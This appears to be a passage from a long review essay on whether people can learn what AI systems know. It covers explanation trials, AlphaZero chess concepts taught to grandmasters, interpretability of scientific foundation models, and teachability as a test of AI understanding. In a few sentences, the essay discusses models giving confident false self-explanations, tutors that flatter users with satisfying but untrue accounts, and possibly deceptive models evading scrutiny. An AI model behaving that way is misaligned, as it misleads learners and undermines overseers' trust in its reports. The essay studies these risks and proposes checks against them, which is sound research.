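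Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned only from practice questions with feedback, 62 also got the language models' explanations, and 42 got short explanations written by experts. The preregistered tests showed no significant difference between the groups on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). A study with groups of this size could easily miss an advantage of less than about half a standard deviation, so the explanations may have helped a little.

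Ai and colleagues then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. On circuits, those given the experts' explanations beat those who had studied alone by about one standard deviation (p = 0.046), but those given the language models' explanations did no better than the group who had studied alone. The experts' explanations were brief and focused on the main decision, while the language models' were longer and more thorough. This result would fit the cognitive window, but the researchers chose the comparison after the main tests had found nothing, so the result needs to be checked in a new trial.

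The language models that acted as judges gave the new, longer explanations higher scores than the hand-made templates from the Island Game and sorting trials, which they found short on context and depth. Yet that kind of template had apparently taught people to win in two moves. Nobody gave the new explanations of the game to human players, who might have learned from them too. The new explanations came from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may write better ones for learners.

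### Language models as stand-ins for learners

Language models can also be used in place of human learners. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 models on adapted versions of five earlier human studies of explanations. In one of those studies, people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol levels. Those who saw how the facts of a case would have to change to reverse the answer got 63.6 per cent of new questions right, compared with 61.4 per cent for those who saw causal explanations and 59.0 per cent for those who saw no explanation. The models took a similar test with invented data and meaningless variable names, so they couldn't rely on facts they had learned in training.

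Kenny and colleagues checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as the human scores did. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The average correlation was 0.71 for the teaching study and 0.65 over all five studies. In the teaching study, 13 of the 14 models had a positive correlation, and eight matched the human order exactly.

Three conditions can be ranked in only six orders, so a random guess would match the human order one time in six and correlate positively with it half the time. The models did much better, but they share much of their training text and were given the same test, so their 14 results are not independent evidence. The human order is also uncertain, because neighbouring conditions differed by little more than two percentage points.

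Ai, Langer and colleagues asked language models to grade explanations, whereas Kenny and colleagues gave language models an explanation and then measured how well they did the task. A grader can reward depth and detail without having to use the explanation. People make the same kind of mistake. In Hase and Bansal's study, students' ratings of explanations didn't predict which ones helped.

The size of the differences matters too. Let μᵢ and μⱼ be people's average scores with two explanations, and εᵢ and εⱼ the amounts by which a model's scores differ from them. Kenny and colleagues point out that the model is sure to put the explanations in the right order if

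|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

A model can therefore score far higher than people and still rank the explanations correctly, provided that its scores are too high by similar amounts for each one. The ranking is more likely to be correct when the explanations are of very different kinds, or when an explanation is compared with none. In the circuit trial, the differences between groups of people were too small to detect, so even a slight variation in the model's error could have reversed the ranking.

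Models that stand in for people may also miss the problem that the cognitive window describes, since they don't share people's limited working memory. Kenny and colleagues found a related problem in a task of classifying short biographies. The models did so well without help that explanations could do little to improve their scores.

Giving language models the circuit explanations and the 15 test questions would compare the two approaches directly, by showing whether the models also did no better than with practice alone. Neither study did this. Kenny and colleagues don't expect language models to replace human trials, and suggest using them to choose which explanations to try on people.

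## Teaching experts what a model has learned

The people in these trials were learning things that somebody already knew, such as how to win at noughts and crosses. A model that outperforms every human may have learned things that no person knows, in which case no expert can write the lesson and it isn't obvious who should mark the answers. The clearest attempt to teach people this kind of knowledge comes from chess.

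### Looking for ideas that chess players don't have

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any human player. Its neural network suggests moves in a position and estimates who is winning. A search then follows promising moves and replies several steps ahead, and AlphaZero plays the move that comes out best.

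McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that the network learned to represent many concepts that human players use, having started with none of them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack. They write M for machine knowledge, H for human knowledge, and M − H for knowledge that only machines have. Their example of M − H comes from Go. In 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol surprised both Lee and the commentators.

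To see whether AlphaZero's chess contains anything similar, Schut and colleagues fed its network positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, then counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. In one late layer, they found 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. They treated this count as a rough proxy for the number of concepts and used it to choose which layers to search. The proxy is very rough, because a direction of variation needn't correspond to a concept.

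Another chess network, with 270 million parameters and the strength of a grandmaster, also seems to depart from human ideas in its deeper layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network's early layers encode concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but that this falls to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain new ideas, or old ones in a form that the researchers' method couldn't detect.

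### From lines of play to a list of numbers

Schut and colleagues started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on Elo, the chess rating scale, so it would score about 61 per cent against the other. The difference between them comes from what AlphaZero learned late in training, which is less likely to be elementary.

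In each position, AlphaZero's search produces the line of play it prefers and several worse ones. Let z_t⁺ be the network's activations at step t of the preferred line, and z_t⁻ its activations at the same step of a worse line. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector v, with one number for each neuron in a layer, and v·z measures how strongly the concept is present. They look for the v that solves this problem:

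minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ at every step t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping it small pushes most of them to zero, so the concept depends on few neurons. As written, the solution would always be a vector of zeros, so in practice the gap between the two sides needs some minimum size. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, and computers can find it reliably.

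Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, the inequality is reversed, because the concept should be weaker in the preferred line. Schut and colleagues also added worse lines that branch off a move or two later, so fewer vectors fit by chance.

### Choosing ideas that another network can learn

This method produces many vectors, and a lot of them represent familiar ideas or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore checked whether they could teach each concept to another network:

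1. They collected prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies the concept's inequalities.
2. For a student, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the prototypes.
3. They trained the student to copy the finished program's choices on some of the prototypes.
4. They tested it on the others.

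This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. In the published examples, students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions of variation in grandmasters' games, and then from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave a closer match for every number of directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining vectors, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

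Both filters test only indirectly what people can learn and what they already know. The student was an earlier version of the teacher, with the same architecture and no trouble remembering long lines of play. It might easily learn a concept that no person could, and the filter might have rejected ideas that a grandmaster would have grasped at once. The novelty filter compares games, so it can count an idea as new when players already know it but rarely get a chance to use it.

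### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

For the final test, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They chose players at this level because of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what they can't yet do alone but can do with help. Ideas new to chess would be most likely to fall in that range for the strongest players.

Each grandmaster got a different set of three or four concepts. They solved four puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers gave them no explanation in words and didn't tell them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

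| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The last score is uncertain. The published table gives 7 out of 15 but a gain of only 6 percentage points, which fits the 44 per cent (7 out of 16) in the 2023 preprint. Either way, the four players together went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving just under half.

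The experts' scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why some scores didn't rise, including harder puzzles in the second set, overthinking and concepts that are difficult to teach. Four puzzles before and four after are too few to tell which reason applies to a particular concept.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average is right, since the players solved 11 more puzzles over 13 concepts, but the standard error looks too small. If the concepts are treated as independent, no set of gains and losses that fits the published counts gives a standard error below about 0.3. The gain is then less than three standard errors from zero, not the seven that the published figures imply. This is still some evidence of improvement, but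 much weaker.

It is also unclear what caused the improvement, because the study had no control group and so couldn't calculate an explanatory effect. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters may simply have started to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that players at this level routinely look for such moves anyway. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles about other concepts, much as some of the student networks were trained on random positions.

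Marking answers by agreement with AlphaZero is reasonable, because it plays better than anyone who could check it. But a player who found a different, equally strong move got no credit. The study also didn't measure results against opponents, so players could have become better at guessing AlphaZero's choices without winning more games.

### A skill that nobody can describe

One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept that Schut and colleagues describe in detail. In one of the first four puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop further, then retreats it to the grandmaster's square after Black attacks it with a pawn. This seems to waste time, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. White can then give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a bishop and a knight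 worth six together. White would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster understood the plan afterwards but called it "not natural".

Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what these two puzzles have in common. Their best description is that the concept exploits the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by placing pieces better. That description would fit a lot of good chess. They also calculated how the vector relates to named concepts, and found links with gaining space and recapturing pieces.

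If the grandmaster did learn the concept, then a concept can be taught without being compressed into a form people can use. The grandmaster can apply it to some new positions, but neither the grandmaster nor the researchers have a short description that would let someone else do the same. The vector is compact, since most of its numbers are zero, but it is no more readable than the weights it came from. Stuart's radiologist is in a similar situation, able to spot tumours but not to explain how.

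### Reading science out of a trained model

In chess, researchers can grade experts' answers against AlphaZero's. But a scientific model can be wrong about the world, so researchers have to check whatever they find in it against new data. Sullivan thinks this kind of evidence matters most. Several groups have recently tried this with foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can serve many purposes.

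The interpretability company Goodfire studied Pleiades, a foundation model from Prima Mente, to find out how it detects Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in the blood. The model relied mainly on the lengths of the fragments. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on fragment lengths alone. Its AUROC was 0.78, meaning it would score a random patient with the disease higher than a random person without it 78 per cent of the time. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* reports that the classifier also worked on an independent group of people, and describes the result as the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

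This was a pilot study, reported by the company that did the work. Still, unlike the chess concepts, the result can be stated in a sentence, and another laboratory can test it without using Pleiades. The result doesn't explain why the disease would change the lengths of the fragments.

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, did something similar on a much larger scale. They used sparse autoencoders to split foundation models' summaries of abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory tests into 4,285 features. They then tested each feature against 141 diseases that patients developed one to four years later, which gave 604,185 pairs. At the usual threshold of 5 per cent, about 30,000 pairs would pass by chance. At a far stricter threshold, 4,463 pairs passed, involving 397 features.

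The researchers then tested these associations on patients whose data they hadn't used to find them. In a separate group at the original site, 69.3 per cent of the associations replicated, as did 74.3 per cent at a second site. At a third site, in another state, 54.7 per cent of the associations from scans and reports replicated. For comparison, the researchers had an AI agent collect known markers of disease from 342,647 published papers. Among the ten best markers of each kind for each disease, 64.8 per cent of their own associations replicated, compared with 41.2 per cent of the published ones.

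Much of this confirms what doctors already know, such as that cirrhosis often precedes liver cancer. The most interesting result is that nearly half of the high-risk features from the scans did not appear consistently in radiologists' reports. Some of these could be warning signs that radiologists miss, and others could be things they see but don't think worth writing down. Holland and colleagues found associations, not causes. They adjusted for some other explanations, such as general illness, but warn that diagnosis codes can reflect how a hospital works as well as how a disease develops.

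Other attempts have had mixed results, even with the same kind of model. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports that researchers extracted a compact algorithm about blood cell development from scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, and that the algorithm is competitive with existing methods. But biologists also want to know which genes control which others, and some had hoped to read this from such models' attention patterns. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) finds that these patterns mostly capture which genes are active together. Two genes can be active together because a third controls both, so the patterns are not enough to show which genes control which.

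Physics provides a clearer failure, because everyone knows what the answer should have been. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), researchers trained a model on the orbits of planets, and it predicted their paths very well. If it had learned Newton's law, its estimates of the force between two bodies would follow

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, on the model's force predictions. The resulting law made no physical sense, and the model seemed to apply different laws to different tasks. Kepler also described the planets' orbits accurately without knowing the law of gravity, so good predictions don't guarantee that the law is there to find. A short formula can also summarise what a model does and still be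 false about the world.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, conclude from this record that interpretability is "about interpreting the model, not the world". They think scientists should build models around reusable mechanisms from the start, because nobody can extract a mechanism that the model never learned. The orbit case supports them, but the Alzheimer's result shows that a model can point researchers to something worth checking without containing the full mechanism. Their objection is strongest when researchers treat what they find in a model as an explanation before testing it on anything else.

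### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to teach chess players concepts without naming them. This worked partly because chess players are used to learning from examples. But without a name for a concept, people have no easy way to discuss what they have learned. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words, on the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Even when a neuron seems to respond to "sentiment", what it responds to probably differs from what people mean by sentiment, and using the familiar word hides the difference. Calling the machine's concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, reminds researchers that they still have to find out what it is.

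A good new word also has a useful level of detail. People would rarely use a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, and a word like "thing" conveys very little. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think that a complete circuit diagram of a network is too specific, like the first word, and that a test of its overall behaviour is too general, like the second.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that existing words aren't enough, even though people can always give a longer description, because long descriptions are hard to combine. Someone who has the word "house" can go on to say "houseboat" and "courthouse", which they couldn't do if they had to describe a house every time. This is a fair point about people who already know the concept, but the experiment by Lage and colleagues suggests some caution with beginners, because people took longer to apply rules when a name replaced a written-out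 combination. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that having a word for something doesn't mean understanding it.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested new words on a small language model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word and trained only its numbers, using requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" followed by answers with some property, such as being very short or flattering. Across seven properties, using the new word moved the model's answers an average of 92 per cent of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples.

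They then asked the model what the new words meant. To check its replies, they replaced each word with its description and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. Long descriptions, which a stronger model wrote by summarising many replies, moved the answers 83 per cent of the way on average, compared with 39 per cent for the best single-word synonyms.

Some of the synonyms worked on models but would not help a person understand the new word. For a word that produced one-sentence answers, Gemma gave the synonym "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. "Lack" also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to four.

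The substitution test therefore shows whether a description works on a language model, not whether a person learns anything from it. Most of the properties were also ideas the researchers already had, so the new words mainly taught the model human concepts. The word closest to a machine concept referred to answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with the new word and 28 per cent of the time when given five examples instead. People can use the word to ask for these answers, but they don't learn from it what the answers have in common.

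### A model that teaches in conversation

A human teacher would notice that a word like "lack" had confused the student and try something else. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) want language models to do the same when they explain themselves. In what they call agentic interpretability, a model actively helps a user understand it over several turns of conversation. The model keeps track of what the user knows and doesn't know, and the user gradually builds a better mental model of it.

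One of their imagined examples is a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, introduce a new concept called "super_chess_37", and design puzzles that lead up to it. The player could ask questions along the way. Schut and colleagues suggest a simpler version that needs no language, in which players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies. This would let players explore what-if questions, which the fixed lines in the original study did not allow.

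Kim and colleagues present a proposal and report no experiments. They acknowledge that models often can't correctly explain their own behavior, much as native speakers can produce correct sentences without being able to state the grammar. This matters because, in the tests of self-explanations described earlier, confident but false explanations made some predictors worse. Adapting to the user could add to the problem, because a tutor that learns which explanations a person finds satisfying might give her more of those, whether or not they are true.

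The method also relies on the model to cooperate, so Kim and colleagues recommend other methods for high-stakes safety work, where a model might be deceptive. They also suggest combining the approaches by questioning a model while changing parts of its network, as surgeons sometimes talk to patients during brain operations. A lying model would then have to give answers consistent with what the researchers could see inside it.

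To measure what the user has learned, Kim and colleagues suggest asking her to apply the model's concept to new examples and comparing her answers with the model's. If nobody can look up the right answers, researchers could measure a later outcome, such as whether a chess player's rating improves. The learner's questions shape the lesson, so no two people get the same one, which makes either test harder to run. Researchers could randomly assign people either to talk with the model or to study its examples alone, then test both groups on the same new positions. This would measure how much conversation helps overall, but not which part of it helps.

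## Teachability as a test of scientific AI

When a student does well after a lesson, we usually assume that the teacher understands the subject. Some scientists want to judge AI systems in the same way. A successful lesson could show that people now understand a result the system produced. It might also show that the system understands the result, but it is much weaker evidence of that.

### A teacher, a student and a referee

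Mario Krenn, Alán Aspuru-Guzik and their co-authors begin *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* with an imaginary oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every chemical reaction and every particle physics experiment. They think it wouldn't satisfy scientists, who would also want to know how it made its predictions. Computers already help people understand things, for example by simulating molecules in more detail than any experiment can show. Krenn and his co-authors also look ahead to an "agent of understanding", a system that understands something new in science by itself. In 2022, after asking dozens of scientists, they knew of no such system.

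They propose two conditions, either of which would be enough to say that a system has gained scientific understanding:

1. The system can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation, and use them in a new context.
2. The system can transfer its understanding to a human expert.

Condition 1 adapts de Regt and Dieks's criterion for an intelligible theory. That criterion is hard to apply to a computer, because everything a computer does is calculation. A physicist can see without calculating that the pressure in a heated can will rise, but a neural network that gives the same answer at once may have done billions of multiplications. Krenn and Champion (2026) say in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that this difficulty led to the idea of testing a system by having it teach.

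In the test, a human or AI teacher explains a theory and its characteristic consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. The teacher passes if the referee can't tell the quality of their explanations apart in various contexts.

The test measures how closely two sets of explanations match. It has no control, so a student who already knew the theory could pass without learning anything. Questioning the student before the lesson as well as after it would reveal this. Without that step, a pass shows only that the teacher and student can explain the theory about equally well.

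*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) raises three more objections. A teacher who understands the theory could fail because the student is a bad learner, and a teacher who doesn't understand it could pass because the student's explanations are equally wrong. The result may also depend on the referee, because the test doesn't specify the contexts or what makes one explanation better than another.

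Krenn and colleagues also say that a machine that truly understands something will be able to explain it to someone else. This makes teaching a necessary condition for understanding as well as a sufficient one, so a system could be judged not to understand something because its students were bad learners. This objection would matter less if teaching were only a sufficient condition, because a system could then fail the test and still understand.

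### Testing the student before and after a lesson

Barman and colleagues, who include de Regt, treat understanding as an ability and propose to measure it with three kinds of question. Some ask for facts, such as the charge of the electron. Others ask for explanations, such as why hedgehogs and bears both hibernate. The hardest ask what would happen if things were different. For example, how would the period of a weight bouncing on a spring change if the spring were stiffer? The period is

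T = 2π√(m/k)

where m is the mass of the weight and k the stiffness of the spring. Someone who understands springs can say without a calculator that a stiffer spring makes the weight bounce faster, and that making it four times as stiff halves the period. An examiner could also ask what would happen if the spring broke. The formula is no help there, so the answer depends on knowing when the formula applies.

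The score is the number of correct answers, with more weight on some questions than others. People, machines and people using machines can all take the same test, so human scores can serve as the comparison. Experts in each field would write the questions and try to keep the answers off the internet. For Barman and colleagues, a high score shows understanding whatever is going on inside the system, because they think understanding consists in being able to do such things. De Regt has continued to look for a common measure for people and AI, according to Middlebrooks (2025), in *Does AI understand what it produces?*

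Barman and colleagues would test teaching by examining the student before and after the lesson, with different questions about the same material. They would also examine the teacher separately, so that nobody mistakes poor teaching for poor understanding. This design is an improvement, but it lacks a control group, such as students who spend the same time on the same material without the teacher.

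Another problem with new science is that nobody knows the answers yet. Barman and colleagues suggest asking a system open questions, keeping its answers and marking them once scientists know the correct ones. This would also stop a system from doing well by repeating published answers, but it could take years.

### Solving problems that were out of reach

Ross King helped build Adam, a robot that formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) argues that the strongest test of an AI's teaching is whether scientists can then solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that were beyond them before.

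King takes this test from Michie's "ultra-strong" grade of machine learning, so the natural control is a group of scientists who get the data without the explanation. Passing the test would show that the explanation added something to the data and that scientists could use what they had learned.

King includes a controlled study of this kind among the evidence he would want for the Nobel Turing Challenge, whose goal is to build AI systems that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. Explanation is one of his nine criteria, which also include correctness, novelty and reproducibility, so he doesn't expect teaching alone to show that a system is a good scientist.

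The scientists would have to take the final test without the AI. King cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did better on average than people working alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. A scientist who solves a harder problem with an AI's help may have learned nothing, since the AI might have solved it faster without her.

"Beyond them before" could also mean either beyond the particular learner or beyond even the best specialists. A biologist who learns standard statistics from a chatbot can solve problems she couldn't solve before, although any statistician could have helped her. Showing that people have learned something new to science would require problems that the best specialists couldn't solve before either.

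### What current benchmarks score

Current evaluations of scientific AI mostly grade the work that the system itself produces. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run code, got the right final answer on 49 of them, for under three dollars each on average. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Without web search, each model got 46, which suggests that they have memorised much of the physics literature.

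The researchers marked only final answers. One problem originally asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. A physicist would normally answer with a formula, but the same formula can be written correctly in many ways, so the researchers added values for the axion's mass and other quantities and asked for two numbers instead. This makes the marking more reliable, but the score doesn't measure whether a system can explain its steps.

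Some of the experts did learn something from the exercise. The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. Nobody tested whether these experts would do better on the next problem, so this isn't the kind of evidence King wants.

Chandra and colleagues don't present their benchmark as a test of understanding. They point out that physicists also have to construct theories, choose questions and turn them into calculations before they have a problem with a checkable answer. In their experience, AI agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard. They say they can't quantify this and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

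Other benchmarks cover more of the research process. *PHYRD* (2026) tests whether models can reproduce and extend published work in theoretical physics, and GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on most tasks in one part of it. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) evaluates agents on physics research from beginning to end. Longer tasks better test how well an agent does research, but they don't measure what a person learns from that research.

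Few trials, if any, seem to have measured what working scientists learn from an AI's discovery. The chess study by Schut and colleagues came close, since the grandmasters were experts and the ideas were probably new to them, but it had no control group. The circuit trial by Ai and colleagues had a control group, but it taught a known strategy to people who weren't specialists. Krenn and Champion call for a "Teacher AI" that would explain machine discoveries to scientists, set them exercises and track their progress, but say they have seen no practical effort to build one.

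### Lessons from a table of numbers

A student can learn from something that understands nothing. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, compare two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of recorded distances. EQUATION uses Newton's formula

d = ½gt²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance, so in their example EQUATION gets 76 per cent of the test questions right and LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent. Someone who thinks that understanding consists in performance could say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Someone who thinks performance is only evidence of understanding could prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. Chen and colleagues don't take sides, but they want researchers to say which of these they mean.

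Suppose LOOK-UP shows a student that an object falls 4.9 metres in one second, 19.6 in two and 44.1 in three. She notices that the distances are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 9, works out that distance grows with the square of the time, and correctly predicts 30.6 metres for two and a half seconds, a time that isn't in the table. Her score has gone up and she understands something new about falling objects, but it would be strange to credit the table with understanding.

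The tests disagree about this case and several others:

| System | Referee test | Questions to the system | Student before and after | Trial with a control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOOK-UP, with a clever student | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| Language model that recites a textbook well | passes | passes | passes | passes with beginners, fails with experts |
| System that understands but teaches badly | fails | passes | fails | fails |
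| System with a theory that nobody can learn | fails | passes, if anyone can mark the answers | fails | fails |

LOOK-UP fails the referee test because the student can explain more than the table can. It fails the controlled trial because the control group would see the same numbers.

Something similar has happened in physics. Krenn's group wrote a program called Theseus, which designs quantum optics experiments and draws each one as a simplified graph. The physicists used it to find a way of producing a certain kind of entanglement. They saw from the graph why the design worked and then extended it themselves to more complicated quantum states. By King's standard, this is a success, although there was no control group and the people who learned from the program had also built it. But Krenn and colleagues had said that for a program like this to have clearly understood its discovery, it would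 have to explain the discovery in terms of quantum theory as well as apply the idea elsewhere.

### Fluent tutors and false explanations

Unlike a table, a language model can answer a student's questions and respond to her mistakes. It could give an excellent course on thermodynamics using only what it has read, and both the model and the student could then satisfy a referee. One might object that the model is only reciting.

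A referee can make it very difficult to pass by recitation. If a theory covers situations that differ in 20 yes/no ways, there are about a million possible situations. If the referee picks 30 at random, a system that had memorised the answers for half of the million would have about one chance in a billion of having memorised all 30. A system that passes must therefore be using something more general than memorised answers. It could still be using a shortcut that fails in other circumstances, so the referee should include situations unlike those in textbooks.

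Choosing experts as students also helps, because they already know the textbook and can't learn much from hearing it recited. But physicists know far less about neighbouring specialties. Chandra and colleagues estimate that their problems would take experts from neighbouring specialties considerably longer to solve than specialists. A model that has memorised much of the literature could teach physicists a great deal about a neighbouring specialty without producing a new idea.

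False explanations are harder to detect. A chemist who believed the phlogiston theory could have taught a student that a candle in a sealed jar goes out when the air can hold no more phlogiston. The student would correctly predict that the candle would go out, and that it would burn longer in a bigger jar. She would also expect a metal to get lighter when it burns, but it gets heavier. A test that included only candles would not have revealed the mistake. Krenn and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether the machine's explanation is true.

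An explanation can also help people without being true of the system it describes, as with the beginners' book on Go. In science, a language model might correctly explain to chemists why a new catalyst works but be wrong about how another program found it. King warns that a fluent explanation may be a rationalisation after the fact. He wants evaluators to check explanations against the evidence and reasoning that produced the result, and a rise in the chemists' scores can't replace that check.

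### Theories that nobody could learn

Krenn and colleagues believe that a machine that understands something can always pass it on, even if it is far beyond what human experts know now. They don't give much of an argument for this. It may be true if people have enough time, good notation and a patient teacher, since scientists regularly teach students ideas that would have baffled earlier generations.

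But we don't judge people's understanding by whether they can teach. A physicist can't teach quantum field theory to a four-year-old, and nobody concludes that she doesn't understand it. After a stroke, she might lose the ability to speak or write but still understand physics. Krenn and colleagues avoid the first problem by choosing a human expert as the student. That is sensible for human science, but there is no obvious reason why understanding should be limited to what human experts can learn.

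Krenn now sounds less sure. He and Champion write that it is uncertain whether people will fully understand solutions the way a superhuman system does. People have to rely on simplified models because they have limited memory and think slowly, whereas a system with different resources might develop models that people can't understand. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) similarly warns that scientists could end up with AI-generated theories that predict experiments extremely well but that no human can comprehend.

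Some evidence suggests that machine discoveries can be hard to learn from. Krenn and two other physicists used AI to design new gravitational wave detectors, and after half a year of analysis they still couldn't see why the designs worked. But they had only the finished designs and no teacher, as the control group would have in King's trial. Their experience shows that a teacher is needed, but not whether a good one would succeed.

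If an AI system had a theory that nobody could learn, the teaching test would wrongly indicate that the system had no theory. It would still correctly show that people couldn't use the theory to spot errors or find analogies with other fields. *The Industrialization of Research* lists both uses among the reasons for wanting theories that people can understand.

The result also depends on who takes part. King notes that an explanation that suits a mathematician may not suit an experimental biologist, and thinks the AI should adapt its teaching to what each person knows. The results of a trial would therefore apply to a particular kind of scientist and amount of teaching. A system that failed to teach graduate students in an afternoon might succeed with their supervisors, or with the same students over a year.

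### A trial with working scientists

Quantum optics and gravitational wave detection would be good fields for a trial, because independent software can check a design without relying on the AI that produced it. The researchers would start with three machine-made designs that outperform the best human ones and that specialists can't yet explain. The trial could then go like this:

1. Physicists take a test on each design.
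2. They spend a day on each one. For one design, they get only the design and the software. For another, they also get an AI tutor that can discuss textbook physics but has no information about the design. For the remaining one, they get a tutor that explains the design. Chance decides which design goes with which kind of help.
3. The researchers take the tutors away and set new problems. The physicists predict roughly what would happen if someone changed part of the design, use the same idea in a different instrument, and pick out a case where the idea wouldn't help.
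4. They take another test a month later.

Chandra and colleagues describe a good way to write the new problems, which is to change a solved problem enough that nobody can guess the new answer from the old one. The software would mark the answers, so a physicist would still get credit for a good solution that the AI had missed.

The explanatory effect is the difference in results between people who have the explanation and people who have only the design. The experiment includes the textbook tutor because even a knowledgeable tutor that knew nothing about the discovery might help a little. The researchers should also check the explanation itself. If the tutor says a certain mirror is essential, removing it in the software should make the detector much less sensitive.

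Finding enough physicists would be the main difficulty. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit of half a standard deviation, a comparison of two separate groups needs about 63 people in each. Far fewer are enough if everyone tries every kind of help, because each person then serves as their own control. The number needed is roughly

n = 2(1 − r)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the size of the benefit in standard deviations and r is the correlation between a person's scores on different designs. With d = 0.5 and r = 0.5, this gives 32 people, or 38 after correcting for the two comparisons with the explanation. They would need 114 working days for the lessons alone. The AI would probably be cheap by comparison. In *FrontierPhysics*, a run with GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting took an average of 1.7 hours and cost about $27.

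If physicists did best with the explanation, they would have learned something from it that they couldn't easily get from the design or a textbook. To find out whether the system understood the design too, the researchers would have to question it separately, as Barman and colleagues suggest. If the explanation made no difference, the researchers could try a different explanation, more time or other physicists before concluding the idea was too hard for people to learn.

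## Results that are verified but not yet understood

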